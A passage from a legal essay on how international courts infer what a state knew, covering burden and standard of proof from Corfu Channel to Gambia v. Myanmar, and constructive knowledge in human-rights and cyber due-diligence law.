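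In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice was willing to draw inferences about the arms traffic itself. It found that arms had passed intermittently through Nicaragua between July 1979 and the early months of 1981. It had no concrete proof of shipments from a particular airstrip, but a Nicaraguan leader had reportedly said that the government took steps to stop the airstrip's use for such purposes. The Court thought that the speed with which the authorities closed this channel strongly indicated that someone had been using it.

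The Court quoted the 1949 passage on control of territory and refused to assume that Nicaragua was responsible for the traffic merely because it crossed the country. It then compared Nicaragua with states that had better means of detection. The United States had used extensive technical resources to track movements by air, sea and land, and had declared surveillance of Nicaragua a high priority, yet the evidence of military aid after early 1981 was very weak. Either the traffic was smaller than the United States alleged, or it was going on without the knowledge of El Salvador's government, which wanted to stop it. The Court reasoned that if El Salvador and the United States could fail to detect the traffic, so could Nicaragua, and that it would be "clearly unreasonable" to demand more diligence from Nicaragua than El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had achieved together.

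The United States said that it had more evidence but would not disclose it because doing so might expose its sources. The International Court of Justice replied that it could not assess evidence it had not seen. It added that, if the evidence existed, it would have expected the United States to use it to disrupt the traffic, for example by arranging strong patrols along the borders of El Salvador and Honduras. The Court needed no special rule about silence here, because the United States was relying on the alleged traffic, and a party that keeps its own proof secret fails to prove its case. A withheld document causes more difficulty when it belongs to the party that does not bear the burden of proof, as XCU did.

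The comparison is persuasive about what Nicaragua could have detected, but less so about what it knew. Officials who are helping smugglers, or who have friends among them, can learn about a shipment without radar. The Court noted a strong will to support the Salvadoran guerrillas among parts of the Nicaraguan population, including some members of the armed forces. It treated this as a reason to believe that sympathisers could have moved arms without the government. But sympathisers could also have told people in the government about the traffic.

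Even so, the result shows that Wright's conclusion does not hold as a general account of the rule. If control of territory shifted the burden of proof, Nicaragua would have had to prove that it did not know, and gaps in the evidence would have counted against it rather than in its favour, as they did. Albania lost because the judges believed that look-outs at known points on the coast would have seen the minelaying. The United States had no comparable evidence of how news of each shipment would have reached the government in Managua.

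### The blacked-out minutes in the Bosnian case

In its case against Serbia over the genocide of the 1990s, Bosnia had copies of documents from the Supreme Defence Council, the body at the top of the Yugoslav military, but parts of them were blacked out. The Council had classified the documents as a military secret, and the government had confirmed that they were a matter of national security. The missing parts might have shown how closely Belgrade was involved with the Bosnian Serb forces.

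Bosnia asked for the unedited documents and argued that, because Serbia had refused to produce them, the burden of proof should be reversed on certain points, most importantly whether the alleged acts of genocide were attributable to Serbia. The International Court of Justice (2007) kept to the ordinary rule that a party asserting a fact must prove it, and it did not order Serbia to produce the full text. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It also said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions, but did not say what those conclusions might be.

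In IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's lawyer Sakib Softić defended his team against the criticism that it had not pressed hard enough. He said it had asked for an order, and the Court had answered that it already had enough evidence. The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, regretted in his dissent how his colleagues had handled the redactions. He thought the refusal should have led the Court to shift the burden of proof, or at least to draw inferences more freely.

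Of these two remedies, freer inference would have been much easier to fit with the Court's earlier decisions, since the Court had allowed it to Britain in 1949 for the same reason. The Court's answer that Bosnia had plenty of other material was also weak on attribution, because thousands of pages about what happened in Bosnian towns and camps cannot replace a record of what the leadership in Belgrade discussed. But Bosnia did have more evidence than Britain had in 1949, because an international tribunal had spent over ten years investigating the war.

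The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could require United Nations members to produce evidence, and defendants could cross-examine witnesses. The International Court of Justice therefore decided to treat the tribunal's findings of fact at trial as highly persuasive unless overturned on appeal, but gave no weight to a charge's inclusion in an indictment. It also relied on the United Nations Secretary-General's report on the fall of Srebrenica because the report was carefully prepared, independent and based on a wide range of sources. Outside investigators can thus reduce an accused state's advantage without changing the burden of proof, as the naval officers the Court sent to Saranda in 1949 did on a small scale.

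The Court also weighs evidence in ways that help an outsider. It prefers evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention when a state's representatives admit something unfavourable to that state. It is cautious about material that was prepared for the case or comes from a single source. A minister's offhand admission may therefore carry more weight than a long report the accusing government prepared for the case.

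### Who can be expected to prove a negative

Two judgments of 2010 refined the rule on the burden of proof. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about a mill on the Uruguayan bank of the river between the two countries, arguing that the river treaty took a precautionary approach and that Uruguay should therefore have to prove the mill would do no significant damage. The Court held that a precautionary approach might affect how the treaty is interpreted but did not reverse the burden of proof. It added that a respondent should still co-operate by providing any evidence it holds that could help the Court decide. This duty helps claimants, but the Court did not say that a respondent that ignores it will lose.

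The Court went further in the Diallo case, where Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, without the procedural rights he was due. The Court said that the ordinary rule on burden of proof was not absolute. Guinea could not generally be expected to prove that officials had not done something, whereas a public authority that has followed the proper procedure can usually produce a document to show it. How much a missing document proves depends on whether the duty normally leaves a written record and on how much time has passed. The Congo said it had told Diallo orally of his right to consular help, but it offered no evidence, and the Court found a breach.

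This reasoning would help a state prove that another government, including one that supervises an AI company, gave no warning or carried out no inspection, since a government that did either should have a record of it. It does not help much with proving that officials knew of a danger, because the accused government would then have to prove that nobody in its ministries did. If it is unfair to make a claimant prove that something never happened, this would be at least as hard on the government.

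### Genocidal intent and the only reasonable inference

In its most important recent decision on inference, the Court found on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The vote was 9 to 6 (EJIL: Talk!, *Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026). Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, notes that this was the first genocide finding against a state and that the Court inferred intent from circumstantial evidence.

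Intent is even harder to observe than knowledge. Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities against Bosnian Muslims proved genocidal intent. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the pattern had to be one that "could only point to" such intent (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). Bosnia did not meet this test for the war as a whole, despite overwhelming evidence of mass killings, but the Court did find that the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide.

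In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered facts that might support an inference of intent, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations, forced displacement, and the burning of Rohingya villages combined with the resettlement of other communities there. It also examined the reports of two United Nations investigations. The Court addressed Myanmar's non-cooperation when discussing how much weight to give the evidence, separately from the burden of proof. This is the right approach because a state's refusal to cooperate may make the other side's evidence more convincing without forcing the state to prove its innocence.

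EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) describes explicit efforts within the Court to change the approach it took in the Bosnian case and a later Croatian one. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, finds that the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. For example, an army may want both to drive a group out and to destroy it. The judges disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for deciding whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

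The same method would have improved the Court's reasoning about Albania. Albania may have kept silent after the explosions to protect an ally, but it could still have known about the mines beforehand. The Court should have tested against the evidence the possibility that Albania discovered the mines only after the explosions, since that would rule out earlier knowledge.

### How certain a court should be about a failure to warn

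None of this settles how convincing the evidence must be. The standard of proof is separate from the burden, and a court can raise or lower it while leaving the burden on the accuser. In 2007 Bosnia asked for the balance of probabilities, meaning that a fact is proved if it is more likely than not, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty and not a crime. Serbia replied that such a grave charge should leave no room for reasonable doubt, the phrase the Court had used about Albania's knowledge. The International Court of Justice adopted neither formula. Its wording in the two cases compares as follows:

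| Case | Allegation | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Connivance in the minelaying | A "degree of certainty" suited to a charge of exceptional gravity |
| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Knowledge of the minelaying | Inferences that leave "no room for reasonable doubt" |
| Bosnian Genocide, 2007 | Committing genocide, including attribution to the state | "Fully conclusive" evidence |
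| Bosnian Genocide, 2007 | Failing to prevent or punish genocide | "A high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" |

In the 2007 Bosnian Genocide case, the Court required fully conclusive evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It cited page 17 of the Corfu judgment, where it had rejected the charge of connivance, and not the test for proving knowledge on the next page. The Court set a separate, lower standard for failure to prevent. It did not explain how much lower, but the standard is plainly well above the balance of probabilities.

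There are good reasons to require somewhat less proof of a failure to warn than of a deliberate attack. The accusation is narrower. The accuser need not prove a hostile plan or an agreement with the attackers, since officials may stay silent out of fear or confusion. The accused state also has the best evidence. If its accuser must rule out every innocent explanation, a secretive government can protect itself by keeping poor records or releasing none. Victims then bear the loss, and the government has less reason to warn anyone next time.

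Krylov, by contrast, doubted that indirect evidence could ever be enough to hold one state responsible to another. Such a finding affects a state's honour and its position among nations, and he wrote that one cannot condemn a state "on the basis of probabilities". His standard would make most accusations of knowledge impossible to prove, but his concern about the gravity of such a finding, which Winiarski shared, is harder to dismiss. A government that knows where the mines are and watches four warships sail towards them is hardly less culpable than the people who laid them, and the Court itself called Albania's omissions grave.

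The standard of proof should depend on the seriousness of the particular accusation, as the 2007 wording provides for failure to prevent, and not on whether the state acted or failed to act. A court should be almost as certain before finding that a government deliberately let sailors die as before finding that it laid the mines. It could accept somewhat less certainty if the accusation is that officials had a report of the danger and failed to pass it on. The finding against Albania is easier to defend on this basis than under the standard the Court announced, although evidence showing only that Albania probably knew may still fall short of a high level of certainty.

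A lower standard of proof would also make it more important to keep the burden on the accuser. If a court both lowered the standard and reversed the burden, a state could lose merely because harm came from its territory and its files were incomplete. The court would then be presuming knowledge from control, which the International Court of Justice refused to do in Corfu Channel.

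## When a state ought to have known

A victim that cannot prove what another government knew may argue instead that the government should have known. Under this rule, called constructive knowledge, the law treats a state as knowing a fact that a properly run government would have discovered, even if no official did. The Court did not apply this rule in Corfu Channel, although lawyers and governments often cite the judgment in support of it. It found instead that the minelaying "could not have been accomplished without the knowledge" of the Albanian government.

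Badawi Pasha recorded that Britain's counsel formally declared that Albania was not responsible unless it had known about the mines, and that Britain did not plead any other fault as an alternative. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo* instead describes Britain as having alluded to a doctrine of liability for risk and even claimed its application. A formal concession should count for more than an allusion, but Azevedo thought the Court was free to consider negligence either way, because Britain wanted compensation and the Court could classify the proven facts differently from the parties.

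### How "must have known" became "should have known"

"Albania must have known" is easy to confuse with "Albania should have known." The first means that, judging by the evidence, Albania did know, while the second criticizes a government that may have known nothing.

Early commentary blurred the difference. Quincy Wright wrote in 1949 that the Court held Albania responsible because it "must have known about the mines, and had been negligent in not warning ships". This is a fair summary, since the negligence he describes is a failure to pass on something Albania knew. But Wright then wrote that Britain had proved Albania's "knowledge and negligence" by inference, as if negligence were another fact Britain had to establish. A reader could easily conclude that Albania's fault was overlooking the mines.

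The page 18 passage on control of territory still gives some support for constructive knowledge. The International Court of Justice wrote there that control "by itself and apart from other circumstances" is not enough, which implies that control together with other circumstances might be. The Court also mentioned what a state ought to have known, which it probably would not have done if this could never matter. This reading is reasonable, but the Court did not say which circumstances would be enough, or that a state would then be responsible.

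The implication is weaker in the authoritative French text, *a nécessairement connu ou dû connaître*, because *a dû connaître* can mean "must have known" as well as "was bound to know". But another difference between the two texts supports the case for constructive knowledge. As a United Nations document on due diligence points out, the sentence about not allowing "knowingly" the use of one's territory has no word for "knowingly" in French. It requires a state only *de ne pas laisser utiliser son territoire* (not to let its territory be used) for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government can let something happen through carelessness, so the French wording leaves more room for negligence than the English, though it does not change the ground on which Albania lost.

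### Two judges who wanted a duty to look

The idea that a state may be responsible for what it should have known appears much more clearly in two judges' opinions published with the judgment.

In *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez*, the Chilean judge agreed with the majority but wanted to restate the law of responsibility for a world of "social interdependence". He began with a duty of vigilance, under which every state must keep a proper watch over its territory and is responsible if it fails to do so and other states or their nationals suffer injury there. He concluded that a state counts as having known, or as having had a duty to know, of harmful acts in any part of its territory where it has installed local authorities. If it claims it was unaware of them, it must prove this.

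Alvarez insisted that this was a consequence of sovereignty, not a presumption. In practice it would work like a presumption, because a state that could not prove its ignorance would lose. Saranda was a port with a garrison, so under his rule Albania would have had to show that its coastguards could not have noticed the minelaying. Britain would not have needed the experts' night-time test or the argument about Albania's telegrams. Alvarez described his opinion as support for the judgment, but his rule is hard to reconcile with the Court's refusal to shift the burden of proof.

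The duty of vigilance he described did not extend to uninhabited areas, differed between land, sea and air, and depended on a state's geography, interests and means. He observed that the United States and many Latin American countries could not watch all of their long coasts. He supported the limit based on means with a Hague Convention of 1907, under which a state need not exercise more vigilance than its resources allow. He acknowledged that much of his scheme was new. He thought that no well-established rules governed state responsibility, and that the Court could create new ones where none existed.

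Alvarez required a state to report dangers "brought to its knowledge", but he also treated it as an international delinquency, his term for an act contrary to the sentiments of humanity, if a state failed to notify others of an act that it merely "had the duty of knowing". The second position is difficult because a government cannot warn anyone about a danger it has not discovered. If it is at fault, the fault is its failure to find out, and the missing warning is only the result. Constructive knowledge therefore depends on an earlier duty to look, or at least to ask.

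Azevedo, the Brazilian judge, based Albania's responsibility on that earlier failure. He filed a dissent because he disagreed with some of the majority's reasons and did not accept that the British passage in October had been innocent. But he was one of the eleven judges who found Albania responsible, so at least one of those votes rested on negligence.

Azevedo was not convinced that Albania knew. Nobody had established who laid the mines, when or how, and Albania had complained repeatedly to the United Nations, which a state with something to hide would not usually do. He noted that the Security Council had felt similar doubts when, at France's suggestion, it replaced "with the knowledge" with "without the knowledge" in its draft resolution, so that the draft said nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Azevedo regarded this wording as more cautious. The Court later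 used almost the same double negative to announce a finding of actual knowledge, which may be another reason why readers have mistaken the finding for something weaker.

Azevedo argued that a claim for money did not require proof of bad faith. If a court cannot establish an intended wrong, it should next consider negligence, and then responsibility without fault, before it leaves the victim uncompensated. In Albania's case he needed to go no further than negligence, for the following reasons:

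- Albania organised its coastal defences in about May 1946 without putting look-outs at the most suitable places. Denta Point was accessible from the sea, so it had no good excuse for leaving that headland unguarded.
- Its plea that the watch was poor counted against it, even if the watch was meant only to stop Greek raiders. A government that forbids all foreign ships to pass without permission can hardly say that it was looking out for only one kind of intruder.
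- Guns faced the place where the mines lay, and Albania could have driven the minelayers off as it had tried to drive off the British cruisers on 15 May. Even if it could not have foreseen the minelaying, it could have prevented it.

He also considered Albania's best excuse, which was that the Allies had refused it a seat on the international boards that organised mine clearance after the war. Syria's representative on the Security Council thought this relieved Albania of responsibility. Azevedo replied that it would matter if the mines had been left over from the war, but the minefield was new and appeared when Albania, by 1946, exercised full sovereignty and was guarding its own coast.

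Azevedo's approach deals better than the majority's with the weakest part of the evidence. The majority could not rely on a lookout post at Denta Point because none had been proven to exist, whereas Azevedo treated the absence of a post as itself the fault. But he then had to show that international law required Albania to have one.

### Too watchful or not watchful enough

Badawi Pasha wrote that a general duty to keep a reasonable watch along one's coast "does not exist and cannot exist". Even if it did, he argued, Britain would have to prove that the explosions resulted from Albania's failure to perform it. He also considered a more modest duty, in which the necessary degree of vigilance depends on the circumstances. To apply it, the Court would need to know what resources and organisation Albania had in 1946, and it did not have that information. He also doubted that a government should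 normally have to foresee minelaying in peacetime and organise its watch accordingly.

Krylov's views are often close to Badawi Pasha's, but his argument was different. He accepted negligence as a possible basis for responsibility and thought a state could not be responsible without some fault. He denied that a coastal state must prevent minelaying in its waters, because even a perfectly organised watch cannot exclude it, especially in peacetime, when coastguards are not at instant readiness. He then applied due diligence to what Albania had done and, given the limited resources of a small country, found no culpable negligence.

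Krylov also accused his colleagues of inconsistency, calling their positions "diametrically opposed". The majority inferred that Albania knew because it had kept an especially close watch, while other judges held it responsible because it had not watched closely enough. Azevedo answered that these were alternatives. Either the watch was good, so the coastguards saw the minelaying and Albania knew, or it was bad and Albania was negligent. Britain could not rely on both at once, but it could win without knowing which was true.

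The answer rebuts the charge of inconsistency but leaves out a third possibility, that Albania kept a reasonable watch and still missed the ships. Azevedo's two alternatives cover every case only if any watch that misses minelayers is inadequate, and Albania would then have had to guarantee that it detected them, not just make a reasonable effort. He tried to exclude the third possibility by relying on Albania's policy. He thought that a state that claimed the right to control every foreign ship in the channel had increased its responsibility to others.

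Badawi Pasha also rejected this argument. He said that international law determines how vigilant a state must be, and that a state cannot raise or lower the standard by exaggerating its rights. To him, Albania's ban on foreign ships even suggested that it wanted less to supervise. He was right that boasting does not create a legal duty. But what a government says about its watch is good evidence of its capacity, which he said the Court lacked information about. After its boasts to the Security Council, Albania was in a weak position to argue that it could not keep a reasonable watch on this coast.

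The majority did not decide whether constructive knowledge is enough, because it found that Albania knew of the minelaying. A claim based on constructive knowledge therefore has to rest on later law.

### The test in later law

For some decades the International Court of Justice continued to base responsibility on actual knowledge. In the Tehran hostages case, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), Iran was responsible because it both knew of the danger to the embassy and was able to act. (UNIDIR is the United Nations' research institute for disarmament.)

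Constructive knowledge developed further in human rights law. ORF's *The responsibility to inspect due diligence in cyberspace* attributes the concept to the European Court of Human Rights and its 1998 judgment in *Osman v. United Kingdom*. A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, and eventually wounded the boy and shot his father dead. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The judges held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. They rejected Britain's proposal for a stricter test, under which only gross negligence or wilful disregard would count. But a claimant who cannot prove what officials knew must still show what should have alerted them, and the family lost because they could not point to a moment when the police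 should have recognised that their lives were in danger.

The International Court of Justice adopted a similar formula in 2007. In the Bosnian Genocide case, it held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk that someone will commit it. Supporters of constructive knowledge have good reason to cite this sentence, but it is a limited precedent for two reasons. First, the duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court said explicitly that it was not laying down a general rule for every obligation to prevent harm. Second, the result did not depend on the words "should normally". The Court inferred actual knowledge, as it had in 1949, finding that the leaders in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk at Srebrenica once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take the town.

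The word "normally" limits the test to what reaches a government in the ordinary course of its work, through police, embassies or intelligence services that function as they should. The test does not cover what only an exceptional effort might have uncovered.

### What states accept in cyberspace

Governments have argued about constructive knowledge most openly over cyber operations. Hackers often attack one country through computers in another whose government has no part in the attack, so the victim's only claim may be that the second government failed to stop it.

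The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law by a group of about twenty experts, treats due diligence as binding in cyberspace. Its rules 6 and 7 require a state to take feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious consequences for that state. The experts thought that constructive knowledge could trigger this duty, but they did not recognise a general duty of prevention.

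The United Nations has been more cautious. In 2015 a group of government experts adopted a voluntary norm under which no state should "knowingly" let anyone use its territory for cyber acts that break international law. A second group explained in 2021 that the norm applies when a state is aware of such an act or "has been notified in good faith". As UNIDIR notes, the second group's report also says that states need not monitor all cyber activity on their territory. The experts thus added notification to awareness but did not include acts that a state should have discovered by itself.

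CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, shows how far governments disagree. Their statements, which date from 2019 to 2024, fall roughly into these groups:

| View of due diligence in cyberspace | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Binding, and applies if a state should have known | African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
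| Binding, without a clear statement on constructive knowledge | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan |
| Not accepted as a binding rule, or not yet | Canada, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |

The states in the first group agree less than they appear to in the table. Sweden accepts constructive knowledge "in principle", and adds that the difficulty of discovering what private hackers do affects what a state should have known. Ireland considers that constructive knowledge can be enough if established "to an appropriate level", but acknowledges that states have no shared understanding of when it is enough or what standard applies. Norway says more specifically that a state should have known of an operation if it would have become aware of it in the normal course of events. This is more likely if the attackers used well-known, easily detected malware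 than if they used something sophisticated and new.

Austria and the African Union both accept the "should have known" test and repeat the Court's warning, from the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, that control of territory is not enough to establish that a state should have known. They use the case to limit constructive knowledge, which is more accurate than citing it as the source of that concept.

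New Zealand opposes the test most clearly. It is not convinced that a binding duty exists for cyberspace, but says any such duty should apply only where a state has actual knowledge. Israel objects to borrowing rules from environmental law, because a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Britain and the United States see too little state practice to support a binding rule. The United States nevertheless believes a state "must take reasonable steps" once someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory, which is close to the UN experts' position of 2021.

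Nine individual states are not many, and eight of them are European. The African Union's common position carries more weight than a single state's, since the organisation has 55 members. But support for constructive knowledge does not yet amount to general agreement, and the latest negotiations have not changed that. Digital Watch reports that in the final talks of a five-year UN process on cyber security, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed at how little the draft included on due diligence.

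Lawyers have also had trouble finding a rule that covers every field. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, set out to examine whether different areas of law understand due diligence in the same way. That study group later ended because it lacked a workable method, according to Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, has so far produced an introductory report. In July 2026 Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, asked for "a more robust analysis" of the "ought to have known" standard, which shows that the Commission has not yet worked out what the standard requires. He believes that due diligence has always involved the vigilance of a good government as well as actual notice.

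### Three ways of not knowing

The disagreement arises partly because "should have known" covers several kinds of ignorance, some much easier to condemn than others.

A government may fail to notice a danger. The sentries at St George's Monastery may have slept while the minelayers passed, or Albania may have had nobody at Denta Point. In either case, no official would have learned anything that called for a reaction. To hold the state responsible, a court has to say what watch the state should have kept, and Badawi Pasha denied that there was a duty to keep watch.

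A government may also lack knowledge because it failed to follow up a warning. Suppose that a look-out had reported unknown ships moving about near Saranda for two hours, and that the officer who took the report did nothing. No Albanian official would have known about mines, but a competent officer would have followed up the report. The state's duty here is only to respond sensibly to warnings it has received, not to keep a general watch on the coast. Similarly, under the UN experts' rule on notification in good faith, a victim's complaint does not prove that an attack is coming from a state's territory, but a state that has received one can no longer claim that it had no reason to look. Japan likewise expects a state to act on a credible notification that a group it supports may be planning a serious cyber operation.

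Deliberate ignorance occurs when officials suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. For example, a commander who believed that an ally was about to mine the channel might order his look-outs indoors for the night. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the United States Supreme Court defined deliberate ignorance as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness and vague suspicion do not meet this definition.

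An official who deliberately avoids confirming a fact does not, strictly speaking, have actual knowledge of it. But he is also quite different from an official who carelessly fails to notice it, because he knows enough to fear what he would find. A court that finds this has made a finding about his state of mind, not only about how well he did his job. Even a state that insists on actual knowledge, as New Zealand does, could therefore treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge without accepting responsibility for everything its officials might have noticed.

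The three kinds of ignorance require different evidence. A claimant can show that a state failed to notice a danger without seeing its files, by comparing its monitoring with what other states would have done. Showing that the state failed to ask requires evidence that a warning arrived, and showing deliberate ignorance requires evidence of what officials suspected. Deliberate ignorance is the most blameworthy of the three, but also the hardest to prove as long as the accused state holds the files. This is a practical argument for a rule on notification, because a victim can keep a copy of its own complaint as evidence that it warned the state.

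### Monitoring and limited means

Most governments that accept that a state can be responsible for what it should have known say that it need not monitor all cyber activity on its territory. These include Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway. Austria and the Czech Republic add that states must respect human rights when they exercise due diligence. A government that read all private internet traffic to protect its neighbours would violate its own people's privacy.

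These positions are consistent only because they require less than total surveillance. Costa Rica requires a reasonable degree of vigilance and basic protective measures, which might include a national emergency response team for computer incidents and a point of contact for other governments. Austria expects every state to have minimum government infrastructure and capacity. A state with such institutions will learn of many dangers without searching for them, because victims, companies and other governments will report them. The state should have known what it would normally have learned through those institutions.

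Some duty of vigilance remains, however. If a state had no obligation to keep any watch or maintain any channel for reports, one could never say that it *ought* to have known anything. States that accept constructive knowledge have on this point sided with Alvarez against Badawi Pasha, even when they say they reject a duty to monitor.

What a state ought to have known depends partly on its means. Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, lists knowledge of the harm and the capacity to take measures as separate parameters by which due diligence varies. The two are connected, since a state needs resources to detect a danger as well as to stop it. Canada, which has not accepted a binding rule, would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an operation it failed to detect, but would expect it to respond once it is aware of the operation.

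It is harder to decide whether to judge a state by its own capacity or by a standard common to all states. The African Union would consider the information, technology, institutions and money available to the particular state. Austria uses the objective standard of an average "good government", although it too takes capacity into account when deciding what measures a state must take. Oyarzábal wants to consider each state's ability without making due diligence completely relative, and points out that better technology means a state should know more.

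If the standard depended entirely on a state's capacity, a government could reduce its obligations by neglecting its institutions. A single standard for every state would hold poor countries responsible for failures they could not have avoided. Austria's minimum is a sensible compromise, provided it is low enough for poor states to meet, with help if necessary. Above that minimum, courts can expect more of states with more resources.

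### Whether a state gains by not looking

A rule that requires actual knowledge can reward ignorance. Albania's look-out posts, its reports about passing ships and its boasts in the Security Council all became evidence that it knew about the mines. If Albania had left the coast unguarded, Britain would have had almost no evidence that it knew. Under a strict version of this rule, a government worried only about liability would keep fewer posts and write fewer reports.

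Governments rarely think only about liability. Albania guarded the channel because it feared Greek raiders, and most states watch their coasts and networks to protect themselves. The legal incentive not to look matters most when the danger falls mainly on foreigners and the government gains from the activity that causes it, because officials then have little reason of their own to investigate.

Azevedo's approach would remove this advantage, since Albania would have lost however well it kept watch. But constructive knowledge does not always remove it. If what a state should know depends on its capacity, a government that buys better detection equipment is expected to detect more than one that buys nothing. States then have an incentive not to acquire the means to look, and only a minimum standard that applies to every state can limit that incentive.

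Constructive knowledge also carries risks. Warning signs are easy to pick out after a disaster, so a court may blame officials for missing something that nobody would have recognised at the time. The danger is greater when no court is involved. Several governments, including those of Denmark, France and Switzerland, hold that a victim state may respond to a breach of due diligence with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed as a way to make another state comply with its obligations. Under a broad "should have known" test, a powerful state could decide for itself that a weaker one had been careless, and retaliate. Britain had already acted on its own authority in 1946, when it swept Albanian waters for mines.

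A notification rule avoids some of these problems, because a state that has received a specific complaint gains nothing by refusing to look into it. The rule works well against a cyber operation that continues for weeks. It would not have saved the sailors in the Corfu Channel, because Britain did not know about the mines until the ships struck them. The first warning of a hidden danger that strikes once has to come from the state where it lies.

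The case for responsibility is therefore strongest where officials ignored a specific sign of danger or arranged not to receive one, and where a state lacked the basic institutions through which warnings normally arrive. In other cases, a court should hesitate to blame a government merely for failing to notice. If Albania's look-outs reported strange ships beside Saranda and nobody asked what they were doing, Albania should have paid compensation even if no official ever learned of the mines. The case against Albania would have been much weaker if two tired soldiers at the monastery had slept through the night.

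## What has to be known, and by which officials

A look-out on the Albanian coast might have known that men were laying mines, that a ship carrying mines was on its way, or only that ships in the channel sometimes have accidents. A government's duty to other states depends on which of these it knows. It also matters which official has the knowledge, since a minister in Tirana may not know what a soldier on a hill above Saranda has seen.

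### Three objects of knowledge

A state can know of a danger at different stages:

- An existing hazard is something harmful that is already in place, or a harmful act that someone has already committed. The minefield off Saranda was an existing hazard.
- A specific danger is harm that has not yet happened but that particular people or events threaten to cause. If a harbour official in Saranda had learned that two ships were bringing mines to the channel, he would have known of a specific danger while the water was still clear.
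- A general risk is the chance that a lawful activity will go wrong. If a licensed yard beside the channel had broken up old mines for scrap, one of them might have drifted off without anyone intending it.

The Corfu Channel case concerned an existing hazard. Britain asked the International Court of Justice to find that Albania knew of the minelaying or, alternatively, that it knew the mines were in its waters. Albania's counsel accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of the minelaying before 22 October and in time to warn shipping. The judges therefore did not have to decide what a government owes when it knows only of a plan or a risk.

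The Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Such an act need not have harmed anyone yet. Britain argued that an unannounced minefield in an international strait already violated the right of innocent passage, which would mean the wrong existed before any ship struck a mine. The phrase also cannot require proof that whoever commits the act is personally breaking international law, because the Court applied it to minelayers whom nobody had identified. But the act must infringe another state's rights, and the judgment leaves open whether it must already have begun.

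Knowledge of a plan is probably enough. A state that lets a ship load mines in its port, knowing the crew will lay them in a neighbour's harbour, is allowing the use of its territory for minelaying even while the mines are still on deck. The law also accepts that people can know about future acts. In Ukraine v. Russia, a case about terrorist financing, the International Court of Justice (2024) defined knowledge as awareness of a fact or circumstance, and held that someone who gives money can know it is to be used for terrorism even if nobody ever uses it that way. The serious risk of genocide in the Bosnian case and the threat to life in *Osman* were also specific dangers, although the duties in those cases came from treaties.

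General risk is harder to fit into the 1949 rule. The owner of the scrapyard is not infringing any state's rights, and a government that licenses him does not know that he ever will. The International Court of Justice also relied on elementary considerations of humanity and on the freedom of maritime communication, neither of which depends on an unlawful act. This is good reason to think that Albania would have had to warn ships about a wreck, or about a mine that had drifted in by itself. But those are existing hazards, and a government's duty to act on the mere chance of an accident needs another basis.

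### When a risk is enough

That basis is the no-harm principle, the customary rule that a state must take reasonable steps to prevent activities in its territory from causing significant harm to other states. This principle also began with actual harm rather than risk. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged property in Washington State, and the tribunal's 1941 award referred to injury established by clear and convincing evidence.

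In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice traced the duty to prevent environmental harm from that award, through Corfu Channel, to its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment. The 2010 statement of the duty no longer included the word "knowingly". It required a state to use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. In 2025 the Court confirmed that the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if none has occurred.

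The most detailed account of what counts as a risk is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover activities that international law permits but that could cause significant physical harm in another country. If a private company runs the activity, the state must set up and apply suitable regulation, but does not have to manage the activity itself.

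The International Law Commission judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer recognized or should have recognized when the activity took place. A factory can therefore be risky even if its owners are unaware of the danger. An accident does not prove there was a risk if no informed observer could have foreseen it at the time, which gives governments some protection against hindsight.

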